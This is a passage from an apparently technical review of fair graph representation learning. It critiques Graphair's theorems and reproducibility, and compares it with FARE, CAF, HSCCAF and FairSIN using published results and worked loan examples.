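Adversarial training can also fail to find the best attacker within a single architecture. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, which the dataset estimates from wording and location. After 50 epochs, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, with 50% expected by chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on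 the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

In their other three tests, the adversary's accuracy also ended near 50%, but new attackers recovered race with 63.1% accuracy, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%. Because the groups in their data were equal in size, 63.1% accuracy means that a classifier with a ΔDP of 26 points could be built from vectors that seemed safe when judged by the adversary's accuracy. This is probably because the adversary trains against an encoder that changes at every step, while the later attackers train on fixed vectors.

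Adversarial training reduced the leak. Without it, attackers recovered race with 64.5% accuracy in the sentiment task. In the other task, adversarial training lowered their accuracy from 71.5% to 63.1%. Using larger adversaries or several at once reduced the leak further, but no variant removed it completely.

Newer work by Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), *10 Years of Fair Representations*, supports this. They tested eight methods on six datasets, using automated machine learning, which searches over many kinds of model and settings, to recover the sensitive attribute. After about 110,000 searches, they concluded that deterministic methods have serious problems removing the attribute. They also give a theoretical reason. A network that never maps two different inputs to the same output can't destroy information about S, only make it harder to extract.

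That argument doesn't prove that Graphair fails, because the fair view depends on random draws and a GCN can give two people the same vector, as it does with persons 1 and 2. But the argument does explain how one attacker can fail to predict an attribute that a stronger attacker can recover. In image classification, *FairNVT* (2026) found that attackers with more hidden layers recovered more of the sensitive attribute than the standard attacker, though the attribute remained much harder to predict.

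McNamara and colleagues also point out that a company wanting its data to look fair has an incentive to test it with a weak attacker.

### When the best attacker can be known

Jovanović and colleagues avoid the search for the best attacker by limiting what the encoder can produce. Their method, FARE, uses a decision tree to sort people into a fixed number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. The best attacker then guesses, for each cell, the group that is overrepresented there. FARE counts the groups in each cell among people whose data was not used to build the tree, adds a margin for sampling error, and calculates an upper limit on ΔDP that holds with 95% confidence.

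On a health dataset with age as the sensitive attribute, a classifier trained on FARE's representation had a ΔDP of 26.2 points, below the limit of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to discriminate as much as possible, and all stayed below the limit. Some of those trained only for accuracy were less fair than the original classifier, so testing only one classifier would have understated how unfair the others could be.

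FARE's best accuracy was at most 1.5 points below that of a model trained on the untouched data. But its limits aren't always useful. In a test on new prediction tasks, one limit was 73 points when the measured gap was at most 20. FARE was also designed for tables of individuals, and Graphair has no such cells to count because the number of possible fair views is enormous. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) seeks a high-confidence guarantee in another way, by defining the optimal adversary as the classifier with the largest ΔDP. In practice, the method has to train that adversary, so again training might not find the best one.

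### The guarantee covers a different input

Even with a perfect adversary, Theorem 1 wouldn't apply to H, the encoder's vectors that the classifier uses in Graphair's published tests. The bound ΔDP ≤ 2a − 1 can apply to H if a is the accuracy of the best possible attacker on H. A researcher could train several attackers to predict the sensitive attribute from the finished vectors. If any of them succeeded, that would prove that a discriminatory classifier is possible, but a stronger attacker might still succeed even if they all failed.

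The theorem also concerns a single random draw of the fair view. Suppose g keeps a person's income value with probability 0.8 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 0. An attacker with one draw can guess the group with 60% accuracy by checking whether the income is blank. With 50 draws, counting the blanks raises the accuracy to about 94%. Anyone publishing fair views from a trained Graphair model would therefore have to consider how many to release. *FairNVT* includes a related test, in which the attacker averages 5 or 50 noisy copies of a representation.

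### Why Theorem 2 is always true

Theorem 2 concerns mutual information, written I(G; G′), which measures how much knowing one graph reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the graphs are unrelated and can't be negative. The theorem states that

−L_con ≤ I(G; G′),

and Ling and colleagues conclude that lowering the contrastive loss keeps the fair view informative.

But L_con is always positive. For each person, the loss is minus the logarithm of a fraction whose denominator is the numerator plus other positive terms. The fraction is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and the loss is positive. The left side of the inequality is therefore negative and the right side is at least zero, so the theorem holds for any view, even a blank one.

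The usual result has an extra term. As *Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning with Information Regularization* (2022) gives it, with k candidates to choose from,

I ≥ log k − loss.

The term log k is the loss from random guessing, so the bound becomes informative once the encoder's loss falls below it. Ling and colleagues took their version from *Deep Graph Contrastive Representation Learning*, which first defines the bound with a factor of 1/N in the denominator. That factor produces the missing logarithm, but a later line of the proof omits the factor.

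For the 403 basketball players, log k is 6.0. The loss of 7.04 in the first round of DIG's sample run would give a bound of −1.04, which guarantees nothing. If training lowered the loss to 5, the corrected bound would guarantee at least 1.0 nats of information, or about 1.4 bits, while Theorem 2 would guarantee only at least −5. The corrected bound can never exceed 6.0, roughly the information needed to pick one player out of 403. It also assumes independent samples, but linked players aren't independent because their vectors draw on the same neighbours.

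A tighter bound on mutual information wouldn't necessarily make a better method. *Deep Graph Contrastive Representation Learning* compared its own loss with the standard one, which gives a tighter bound, and the model trained with the standard loss was less accurate on all four citation networks.

### Information about what?

The larger problem is that I(G; G′) counts every kind of information equally. Suppose each person has three yes-or-no features, independent of one another and each true of half the people. The people who live in district B are exactly those in group 1, the people who own homes are exactly those who repay loans, and playing chess is unrelated to either group membership or repayment. The table compares three fair views that each keep one feature, and it ignores links.

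| Feature kept | Information about the original features, per person | About repayment | About group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in district B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Owns a home | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Plays chess | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

A lender needs the second view, but a measure of total information can't distinguish it from the other two. An exact copy of the original would score highest on that measure, yet it would reveal every person's group. Graphair's adversarial loss is supposed to rule out the first view, but neither theorem implies that the augmented graph is more likely to preserve information about home ownership than about chess.

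The proof of Theorem 2 even treats the sensitive attribute as useful information. Ling and colleagues define the original graph as A, X and S together, and the fair view as A′, X′ and the same S, so the two share all the information in S whatever g does. If the six loan applicants' groups were set by independent fair coin tosses, a fair view with every link added and every feature blank would still share six bits with the original.

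### What equal treatment costs in accuracy

Hiding S can also conflict with predicting the labels, however good the method. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum for the errors. Let p₀ and p₁ be the two groups' shares of positive labels, r₀ and r₁ their shares of positive predictions, and E₀ and E₁ their error rates. If 60% of a group repays and the lender approves 50%, at least 10% of the decisions must be wrong. In general, r can differ from p by no more than the error rate. The base-rate gap is the absolute value of

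p₀ − p₁ = (p₀ − r₀) + (r₀ − r₁) + (r₁ − p₁),

and the three brackets are no larger than E₀, ΔDP and E₁, respectively. Therefore

E₀ + E₁ ≥ base-rate gap − ΔDP.

With 100 people in each group and base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a perfect predictor has a ΔDP of 20 points. For ΔDP to be zero, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more, and overall accuracy can't exceed 90%. The table shows three ways to reach that maximum with a ΔDP of zero.

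| Approved in each group | Errors in group 0 | Errors in group 1 | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 reliable borrowers refused | none | 33 |
| 50 | 10 reliable borrowers refused | 10 defaulters approved | 17 |
| 60 | none | 20 defaulters approved | 0 |

The bound sets the minimum total number of errors, but not whether borrowers or the lender bear them. The first lender turns away a third of group 0's reliable borrowers, while the third lender turns away none but makes 20 bad loans. If a ΔDP of 5 points is acceptable, the minimum falls from 20 errors to 15.

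When groups differ in size, overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in the smaller group. If group 0 has 90% of the people, a lender could approve 60% of each group, make no errors in group 0 and have a 20% error rate in group 1, yet still be 98% accurate overall.

Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for representations, in which the total variation distance between the groups takes the place of ΔDP. In terms of the best attacker,

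E₀ + E₁ ≥ base-rate gap − (2a − 1).

If someone publishes a graph that hides S completely, a is 50% and every user faces the full minimum of 20 points, including users who have no interest in demographic parity. A doctor predicting a disease that really is more common in one group couldn't accept a larger ΔDP in exchange for fewer errors. Better edits can't remove this minimum, because the labels themselves carry information about S.

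The minimum is often far below the errors a model already makes. Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on census data, predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a gap of 19.7 percentage points. All figures in the table are in points. A higher weight puts more emphasis on defeating the adversary.

| Adversary's weight | ΔDP | Sum of the groups' error rates | Minimum sum | Overall error |
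|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.9 | 27.5 | 0.8 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6 | 8.4 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

Raising the adversary's weight from 0 to 5 removed most of the gap and increased the overall error by only 0.9 points. The minimum rose by almost 16 points, but the model already made more errors than the new minimum, so it could reach near-parity largely by making different errors. Raising the weight to 50 reduced ΔDP by another 0.4 points and added 6.5 points to the sum of the error rates. Most of that increase came from the training method, since the minimum barely moved.

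The difference between the two groups' error rates hardly changed, from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 with the highest weight. Zhao and Gordon prove that hiding S helps equalise error rates if the labels contain little noise and the same decision rule is best for both groups. They attribute the remaining difference to the census data not meeting these conditions.

Graphair's results on Pokec-z would be compatible with an even larger base-rate gap. About 32% of its predictions there are wrong, so if the two groups have similar error rates, those rates add up to about 64 percentage points. The theorem's minimum would constrain Graphair only if the base-rate gap were about that large. Graphair's small loss of accuracy on Pokec is therefore consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theorem, but it is little evidence of how much accuracy a model that predicted the labels well would lose under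 parity.

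## The attempt to reproduce Graphair

Nijdam, Sprott and two colleagues at the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiments that Graphair's designers had published. Their paper, *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations*, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They tested three claims: that Graphair consistently outperforms other methods at classifying nodes, that its changes to links and to features both reduce bias, and that it learns to produce fairer graphs without a fixed rule. They fully confirmed the last two claims but only partly reproduced the first. They also tried Graphair on a new task, predicting links.

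### Code, settings and training time

Nijdam and colleagues used the version of Graphair in the DIG library, which differs from the code behind the original paper. They also set random seeds that the library had left unset. Their initial results didn't match the published ones, so they wrote to Hongyi Ling. The correspondence helped them fix a bug in the code and clarified several settings that the original paper doesn't give. Nijdam and colleagues don't describe the bug, so other users of the library can't tell whether it affected their results.

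The largest change was in training time. Ling and colleagues had reported training all their models for 500 epochs. On Ling's advice, Nijdam and colleagues trained for 10,000 epochs on the two Pokec graphs and kept 500 for NBA. When they compared training lengths on Pokec, accuracy and fairness both improved with more epochs, so following the published description exactly would have produced worse results there.

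Other settings differed too. Both teams tried values of 0.1, 1 and 10 for α, the weight on defeating the adversary, and γ, the weight on reconstructing the original graph. But Ling and colleagues fixed β, the weight on keeping people distinguishable, at 1, while Nijdam and colleagues list 0.1 for NBA and 10 for Pokec-z. Their γ on Pokec-z is 0.1, a hundredth of β, whereas in the original search γ was never less than a tenth of β. The replicated Pokec-z model was therefore trained with less relative weight on keeping the original links, which may have affected its accuracy.

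### Smaller gaps and lower accuracy

Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, then ΔDP and ΔEO in points.

| Graph | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| NBA | 69.36 / 2.56 / 4.64 | 68.54 / 1.31 / 5.34 |
| Pokec-z | 68.17 / 2.10 / 2.76 | 65.22 / 1.32 / 2.24 |
| Pokec-n | 67.43 / 2.02 / 1.62 | 65.76 / 0.72 / 0.41 |

The NBA results were close to the original ones. The test set is so small that different predictions for one or two players would account for the differences. On the Pokec graphs, both gaps were smaller than in the original, but accuracy was 3.0 points lower on Pokec-z and 1.7 points lower on Pokec-n.

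The replicated models were less accurate than the originals but had smaller fairness gaps, so the attempt reached a different point on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness rather than failing outright. Replacing some predictions with coin flips would also shrink the gaps, but on Pokec-z it would lose more accuracy. Cutting the original model's ΔDP from 2.10 to 1.32 this way would mean replacing 37% of its predictions, which would lower accuracy to about 61%, compared with 65.2% for the replicated model.

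The results may differ partly because the teams chose their settings differently. Ling and colleagues reported the most accurate model from their search. Nijdam and colleagues reported the "best outcome" without defining it. If they gave weight to fairness, they would have chosen a fairer and less accurate model even with identical code.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because their results also fell short when they plotted accuracy against ΔDP. On Pokec-z, the results followed a similar trend to the original but at lower accuracy, and on Pokec-n they couldn't reach the original's higher accuracies. Graphair therefore didn't have a better trade-off than the other methods on every graph, so they judged the claim that it is consistently superior to be only partly reproduced. They suspect that their experimental set-up still differs slightly from the original.

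Retraining Graphair could also affect the results. The replication's accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.01 points on both Pokec graphs, but this probably excludes the variation from retraining, and the original figures may exclude it too.

Nijdam and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from the original paper, but their table appears to swap those methods' Pokec-z and Pokec-n scores. The original lists Pokec-z first and the replication lists Pokec-n first, but the replication reordered only Graphair's scores to match. For example, GRACE's 68.25% accuracy on Pokec-z appears under Pokec-n. *Unbiased GNN Learning via Fairness-Aware Subgraph Diffusion* (Alchihabi and Guo, 2025) gives these scores in the original order.

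With the swap corrected, the replicated Graphair was slightly more accurate than FairWalk and NIFTY on Pokec-n and had much smaller gaps. On Pokec-z it was the least accurate method, almost two points below FairWalk. The swapped table instead shows it as the least accurate method on Pokec-n and level with FairWalk on Pokec-z.

### Switching off one kind of edit

Nijdam and colleagues then repeated the test in which Graphair can change only links or only features. The cells again show accuracy, ΔDP and ΔEO.

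| Version | NBA | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Graphair | 68.54 / 1.31 / 5.34 | 65.22 / 1.32 / 2.24 | 65.76 / 0.72 / 0.41 |
| Without edge changes | 72.68 / 2.95 / 9.05 | 69.25 / 6.56 / 6.73 | 67.26 / 2.11 / 1.37 |
| Without feature masking | 67.79 / 10.73 / 26.79 | 57.91 / 5.19 / 6.34 | 64.61 / 3.83 / 3.18 |

In the replication, switching off either kind of edit increased both gaps on all three graphs. The original paper by Ling and colleagues had found the same, but the sizes of the effects are very different. On Pokec-z, switching off feature masking raised ΔDP by only 0.24 points in the original test and by 3.9 points in the replication. On NBA, ΔDP without masking rose to 5.0 in the original test and 10.7 in the replication. The evidence that both kinds of edit help is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which one matters more.

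Nijdam and colleagues' table shows that accuracy rose by 1.5 to 4.1 points without edge changes and fell by 0.8 to 7.3 points without feature masking. Their text says that accuracy rose on every graph when they removed feature masking, but they probably named the wrong component, because the explanation that follows is about edges. They suggest that the classifier can exploit the network's homophily when the original links are left in place, which makes it more accurate and less fair.

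However, Graphair's encoder receives the original links at prediction time in either case, so the difference must arise during training, when edge changes push the encoder to rely less on those links.

On Pokec-z without edge changes, the replication had an accuracy of 69.25% and a ΔDP of 6.56 points, close to the original's 69.34% and 5.75 points. With edge changes but no feature masking, accuracy was 57.9% in the replication and 67.0% in the original. The unexplained difference therefore seems to come from how Graphair learned to edit links, which would fit the weaker reconstruction term.

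Nijdam and colleagues repeated the original comparisons of sensitive homophily and of each feature's correlation with S to test whether Graphair produces fairer graphs. Homophily was lower in the fair views, and the correlations were generally lower too. For Pokec, they measured a sample because the full graphs needed too much memory. Neither they nor Ling and colleagues reported how well a newly trained attacker could predict S from the finished graphs.

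### Measuring fairness between pairs

Nijdam and colleagues also tested whether Graphair's vectors work for another task, link prediction. They represented each pair of nodes by multiplying the two nodes' vectors entry by entry, so that (1, 3) and (2, 0.5) give (2, 1.5), and trained a classifier to predict from the result whether the two nodes are linked.

The reproduction study measured ΔDP in two ways. The mixed measure, taken from FairDrop's tests, compares pairs of nodes from the same group with pairs from different groups. The subgroup measure keeps each combination of groups separate and takes the difference between the highest and lowest rates.

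Suppose a friend-recommendation system considers four pairs within group 0, four within group 1 and four between the groups. It recommends all four links within group 0, none within group 1 and two between the groups. Half of the same-group pairs and half of the different-group pairs get a recommendation, so the mixed ΔDP is zero. The subgroup ΔDP is 100 points, because the system recommends every link within group 0 and none within group 1.

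Nijdam and colleagues also broadened ΔEO to count unequal rates of wrongly predicted links, which the usual ΔEO ignores. Their version takes the larger of two differences between groups in the rate of predicted links, one among pairs that have a link and one among pairs that don't.

The mixed ΔDP has the same problem with base rates as the ordinary version. In Pokec-z, 95% of links stay within a region, compared with about 54% of random pairs. In a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, about 64% of same-region pairs would be linked, compared with 9% of different-region pairs. A perfect predictor would therefore have a mixed ΔDP of about 55 percentage points.

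### Results on three citation networks

The test used the same citation networks as FairDrop's, Citeseer, Cora and PubMed, whose features record the words in each paper's abstract. The "sensitive attribute" is again a paper's topic, with six categories in Citeseer, seven in Cora and three in PubMed. Predicting that papers on the same topic cite one another doesn't discriminate against anyone, so results on these graphs can show whether a method evens out predictions between categories, but they provide little evidence about whether it protects people.

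The adversary had to predict one of several topics instead of one of two groups. Nijdam and colleagues compared Graphair with FairDrop and with FairAdj, which learns a new adjacency matrix. Each table cell shows accuracy in per cent, followed by the mixed and subgroup ΔDP in points.

| Method | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairAdj, 5 epochs | 77.1 / 33.8 / 65.6 | 76.6 / 38.9 / 78.5 | 83.7 / 40.8 / 40.7 |
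| FairAdj, 20 epochs | 73.5 / 26.0 / 56.5 | 73.0 / 29.3 / 83.3 | 76.1 / 37.2 / 53.4 |
| FairDrop with GCN | 87.3 / 46.7 / 68.9 | 90.4 / 58.2 / 93.6 | 92.3 / 44.2 / 54.1 |
| FairDrop with graph attention | 86.3 / 45.0 / 68.4 | 85.4 / 53.2 / 84.7 | 92.2 / 43.7 / 54.5 |
| Graphair | 79.2 / 40.5 / 2.9 | 75.2 / 38.7 / 37.9 | 82.3 / 37.6 / 36.4 |

Graphair had smaller gaps than FairDrop on every measure, but its accuracy was 8 to 15 points lower than FairDrop's with a GCN. Its accuracy was similar to FairAdj's. The 20-epoch version of FairAdj had the smallest mixed ΔDP on all three networks, though only by 0.4 points on PubMed. Nijdam and colleagues conclude that Graphair's trade-off is comparable to that of the other methods on the mixed measure and better on the subgroup measure.

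The Citeseer result behind that conclusion can't be correct, given how the measures are defined. Each category in the mixed measure combines several subgroups, so its rate of predicted links is an average of theirs. Two such averages can't differ by more than the highest and lowest subgroup rates do. The subgroup ΔDP must therefore be at least as large as the mixed ΔDP, but for Graphair on Citeseer the subgroup ΔDP is 2.9 and the mixed ΔDP is 40.5. The subgroup figure is also lower than the mixed one on Cora and PubMed, by about a point.

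The two measures may come from different runs or different sets of pairs, or the table may contain an error. If the mixed figure for Citeseer is right, the subgroup ΔDP was at least 40.5 points. That could still be lower than FairAdj's 56.5, but the near-parity in the table would disappear. On Cora, Graphair's advantage is too large for a correction of a point or two to matter. Its ΔEO between subgroups was also much smaller there, at 13.3 points compared with more than 97 for every other method. Such high values are more likely with many subgroups. Seven topics form 28 combinations, and one with few citations can produce an extreme rate by chance.

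### Later scores for node classification

Few later papers independently check Graphair's results. Alchihabi and Guo include Graphair in their comparison, but all nine averages and nine standard deviations match the original paper to the last decimal. They used the same data splits and evidently copied the scores, so their table doesn't count as another replication.

*Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) reports different scores. The paper introduces FairGDiff, which generates new graphs whose links depend less on the sensitive attribute, and compares it with Graphair and ordinary contrastive learning. The cells show accuracy, ΔDP and ΔEO.

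| Graph | Ordinary contrastive learning | Graphair |
|---|---|---|
| NBA | 70.78 / 9.60 / 32.27 | 72.06 / 22.70 / 40.57 |
| Pokec-z | 61.97 / 2.37 / 3.44 | 62.52 / 5.88 / 7.87 |
| German | 72.58 / 18.82 / 15.53 | 73.69 / 4.89 / 4.58 |

Graphair reduced the gaps on German but had larger gaps than ordinary contrastive learning on NBA and Pokec-z. Its ΔDP on NBA was nine times the original figure. However, the set-up differed from the original. The paper describes gender, not region, as the sensitive attribute on Pokec, and it uses a GCN as the final classifier where Ling and colleagues used a small ordinary network. A GCN averages the vectors over neighbours again, which could widen group differences that Graphair had reduced. The paper also doesn't give its settings for Graphair, and a team proposing a rival method has less reason to tune Graphair carefully. The result suggests that Graphair's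 small gaps may not carry over to a new set-up, but it doesn't disprove the original figures.

### Later scores for link prediction

*Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) tested Graphair on link prediction, where it did better by the usual parity measure. The tests used six graphs, including NBA, German, Credit and both Pokec samples, and scored each pair of people by the inner product of their Graphair vectors. The mixed ΔDP rounded to zero on five graphs and to one percentage point on Pokec-z, the best overall result of any method tested. On NBA, 69% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pairs were actually linked, and on Credit and Pokec-z almost all were.

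Mattos and colleagues argue that these small gaps are misleading, because link prediction normally produces a ranked list. Kariotakis and Konar note that the task has no standard cut-off for turning scores into decisions, and compute the mixed ΔDP directly from the scores. Suppose a model gives every same-group pair a score of 0.501 and every different-group pair 0.500. The average scores differ by only 0.1 percentage points, yet every same-group pair ranks above every different-group pair. Users who look only at the top suggestions would never see anyone from the other group.

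Mattos and colleagues use the NDKL measure. At each position in the ranking, it compares the mix of pairs so far (within group 0, within group 1 and between groups) with the mix of links in the original graph. Positions near the top get more weight, and zero means a perfect match throughout. Graphair scored 0.67 on Credit and 0.26 on Pokec-z, while FairWalk scored 0.06 and 0.07. On the other four graphs, Graphair scored between 0.07 and 0.13.

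Mattos and colleagues' method, MORAL, had the lowest score on every graph, between 0.01 and 0.04. This is unsurprising, since MORAL fills each position in its ranking with the type of pair that brings the mix closest to the same target. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026), which re-examined this work, also found that the mixed measure can hide unequal exposure between types of pairs and that MORAL reduces this inequality.

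NDKL also rests on a debatable assumption, that the original network's mix is the fair one. In the Pokec samples used by Mattos and colleagues, only 5% of links connect different groups. They call the attribute gender, but that share matches Dai and Wang's counts for region. A ranking in which 95% of suggestions stay within a group would therefore score close to perfectly, even though FairDrop tries to reduce that segregation and Graphair's learned edits did reduce it.

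## Methods that protect the task's information directly

Graphair trains without task labels, so it can't distinguish links that only reveal group membership from links that also help to predict the label. FairDrop, FairAug and EDITS have the same limitation. Sorting the seven links among the six loan applicants by group and by repayment shows the difference between the two kinds of link.

| | Both repaid or both defaulted | One repaid, one defaulted |
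|---|---|---|
| Same group | 1–2, 4–5 | 1–3, 2–3, 4–6, 5–6 |
| Different groups | none | 3–4 |

At its strongest setting, FairDrop deletes all six links in the top row. Four of them join a borrower who repaid to one who defaulted in the same group. Averaging over these four links blurs the difference between repayment and default and makes the groups easier to separate. The other two, 1–2 and 4–5, also reveal group membership, but each joins two people who repaid, so deleting them discards evidence about repayment.

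A lender who knew the labels could delete only the four harmful links. Sensitive homophily would fall from 86% to 67%, and label homophily, the share of links that join people with the same label, would rise from 29% to 67%. After one round of averaging, the lender would approve everyone except person 6 at the cut-off of 42. Five of the six decisions would be correct, compared with four on the full graph or after FairDrop. ΔEO would be zero, compared with 50 points in both of those cases. ΔDP would fall from 67 points on the full graph to 33, whereas FairDrop reduced it to zero.

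### CAF: learning from matched people

A lender doesn't know most of the labels, so a practical method has to guess them. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAF, which first trains an ordinary GNN on the labelled nodes, then uses its predictions as pseudo-labels for the rest.

CAF divides each person's vector into two halves. The content half, c, should contain what predicts the label, and the classifier uses only this half. The environment half, e, should contain whatever depends on S. To separate them, CAF finds each person's ten nearest matches in the data with the same label in the other group, and the ten nearest with a different label in the same group.

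Person 1, for example, repaid and earns 60. Of the two people in group 1 who repaid, person 5 has the same income, so training pulls the content halves of persons 1 and 5 together. They live in different districts, so c must lose information about district but can keep income. By contrast, NIFTY flips only the recorded group in its copy of person 1, and the result may describe somebody who couldn't exist.

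The training objective is

L_pred + α·L_inv + β·L_suf.

L_pred is the error in predicting the labels. L_inv penalises differences between the content halves of people matched across groups, differences between the environment halves of people matched across labels, and any overlap between the two halves of each person's vector. L_suf requires the full vectors to reproduce the graph's links, so that the encoder can't minimise L_inv by discarding all information.

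Compared with plain GraphSAGE, CAF lowered ΔDP from 23.8 to 6.6 points on German, from 8.6 to 2.3 on Bail and from 10.9 to 8.6 on Credit. AUC fell by two to three points on German and Credit and rose by one on Bail.

### HSCCAF: editing links with guessed labels

*Homophily-aware Supervised Contrastive Counterfactual Augmented Fair Graph Neural Network* (Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and colleagues, 2026) adds a graph-editing phase to CAF. The method, HSCCAF, needs task labels for some nodes and the sensitive attribute for every node. After the same preliminary training, it deletes every link between two people who belong to the same group but have different pseudo-labels. This rule has no settings to tune and needs one pass through the list of links.

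A short calculation supports the rule. Let m be the number of links, N_c the number that join equal labels and N_s the number that stay within a group. Deleting k links of the chosen kind changes

label homophily from N_c/m to N_c/(m − k), and

sensitive homophily from N_s/m to (N_s − k)/(m − k).

Deleting these links can only raise the first and lower the second, and no other kind of link has both effects when deleted. But this guarantee applies to the guessed labels used to choose the links.

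Suppose the preliminary model is the lender's original rule, which approved persons 1 to 4. HSCCAF would then delete only 4–5 and 4–6. It would keep every link within group 0 and remove one of the two links between reliable borrowers. Label homophily, measured with the true labels, would fall from 29% to 20%. If the preliminary model instead approved everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1, HSCCAF would delete no links, even though that model would be about as biased as possible.

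The published figures suggest that wrong guesses matter in practice. HSCCAF keeps all between-group links, so the number of links it deleted can be calculated from the change in sensitive homophily. On German, sensitive homophily fell from 80% to 74%, which implies that HSCCAF deleted about 23% of the links. Label homophily rose from 59% to 62%, but it would have risen to about 77% if all the deleted links had joined people with different labels.

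Assuming these homophily figures use the true labels, about half of the deleted links on German joined people with the same label. On Credit the share was about 60%, hardly better than the 67% expected from random deletion. The edit was more accurate on the basketball graph, NBA, where the share was about 23%, compared with 40% for random deletion.

The second phase trains on the edited graph with CAF's three losses and two new ones. A supervised contrastive loss pulls together the content halves of labelled people with the same label, whatever their group, and pushes apart those with different labels. An environmental loss, which has no counterpart in CAF, pushes apart the environment halves of people from different groups.

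Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues tested HSCCAF on five graphs with five random splits each. Each cell shows balanced accuracy in per cent, then ΔDP and ΔEO in points. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on the two labels, so a constant prediction scores 50%.

| Graph | GraphSAGE | CAF | HSCCAF without editing | HSCCAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 60.9 / 7.1 / 6.3 | 57.6 / 4.5 / 6.2 | 57.6 / 5.4 / 8.8 | 60.0 / 2.9 / 3.4 |
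| Bail | 81.8 / 6.7 / 5.5 | 85.6 / 6.4 / 2.1 | 84.8 / 5.1 / 2.0 | 84.7 / 5.6 / 1.6 |
| Credit | 69.5 / 6.4 / 4.9 | 67.4 / 5.0 / 4.7 | 69.0 / 6.9 / 6.1 | 69.1 / 2.9 / 2.1 |
| NBA | 65.8 / 9.2 / 12.9 | 67.9 / 8.5 / 4.3 | 67.0 / 5.3 / 8.2 | 67.6 / 5.2 / 4.7 |
| Pokec-n | 64.4 / 1.6 / 2.2 | 62.4 / 1.6 / 1.8 | 63.1 / 1.5 / 1.9 | 64.3 / 1.3 / 1.7 |

HSCCAF had a smaller ΔDP than CAF on every graph and a smaller ΔEO on all but NBA. Its balanced accuracy was at most about one point lower than CAF's, and it was about two points higher on three graphs. The differences on Pokec-n are tiny because plain GraphSAGE already treated the groups nearly equally there. On Bail, only 53% of links connect people in the same racial group, so the edit had little to correct, and ΔDP was slightly smaller without the edit. FairGNN had a smaller ΔDP on Bail (3.3 points), but its balanced accuracy was only 78.3%.

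Editing helped most clearly on Credit, where ΔDP fell from 6.9 to 2.9 points with no loss of balanced accuracy. Yet using the guessed labels to choose links on Credit seems to have worked only slightly better than chance. The improvement may come mostly from having fewer within-group links, as with FairDrop, and not from protecting the label. Deleting the same number of within-group links at random would test this, but Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues don't report that comparison.

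### FairSIN: adding features from the other group

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FairSIN*, object to removing any links or features, because whatever is removed may also carry useful information. They propose to cancel out the trace of S by adding information about each person's neighbours in the other group.

In the simplest variant, FairSIN-G, every between-group link gets a weight of 1 + δ and every other link keeps a weight of 1. This can't help people who have no such links, and on Pokec-n that is 46,134 of the 66,569 users. FairSIN-F therefore trains a small network, M, to predict the average features of a person's other-group neighbours from the person's own features. M learns from people who have such neighbours and then makes predictions for everyone. The new features are

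x̃ = x + δ·M(x).

If M predicts well, the change multiplies the gap between the groups on any linear score by (1 − δ). The gap is zero at δ = 1 and reverses direction above it. The full version of FairSIN repeats the addition at every layer of the GNN and trains both on the task labels and against an adversary.

The loan example shows that adding can erase information too. Only persons 3 and 4 have a neighbour in the other group. Person 3 earns 60 and has a neighbour who earns 30, while person 4 earns 30 and has a neighbour who earns 60. A straight line through these two cases predicts 90 minus a person's own income, so adding the prediction to that income at δ = 1 gives everybody a new income of 90. This removes the group difference in income, along with all other information the lender could have got from income.

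Two cases are far too few to train on, but the limit applies to any M. Yang and colleagues describe the added features as a source of extra information, yet FairSIN-F calculates them from x alone, so they can't give a model any information about a person that x didn't already contain. And if different values of x always give different values of x̃, information about S is harder to extract but still there, which is Cerrato and colleagues' objection to deterministic methods.

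In Yang and colleagues' own test with a GCN on Pokec-n, the variants compared as follows.

| Version | Accuracy | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 68.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| FairSIN-G | 68.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| FairSIN-F | 68.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Full FairSIN | 69.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Reweighting links was less reliable elsewhere. With GraphSAGE on Bail, FairSIN-G raised ΔDP from 1.1 to 4.0 points, while FairSIN-F lowered it to 0.7. Unlike HSCCAF, FairSIN-F never uses the task labels, so its output can serve any later task, but it has no direct way to protect the information that a particular task needs. Later benchmark studies tested FairSIN under other conditions and found less favourable results.

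### Replacing neighbours with similar people

Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, that discarding everything tied to S inevitably discards some of what the task needs. FairSAD, which Kariotakis and Konar include in their review, is motivated by the same concern but isolates the sensitive information in a separate part of the vector.

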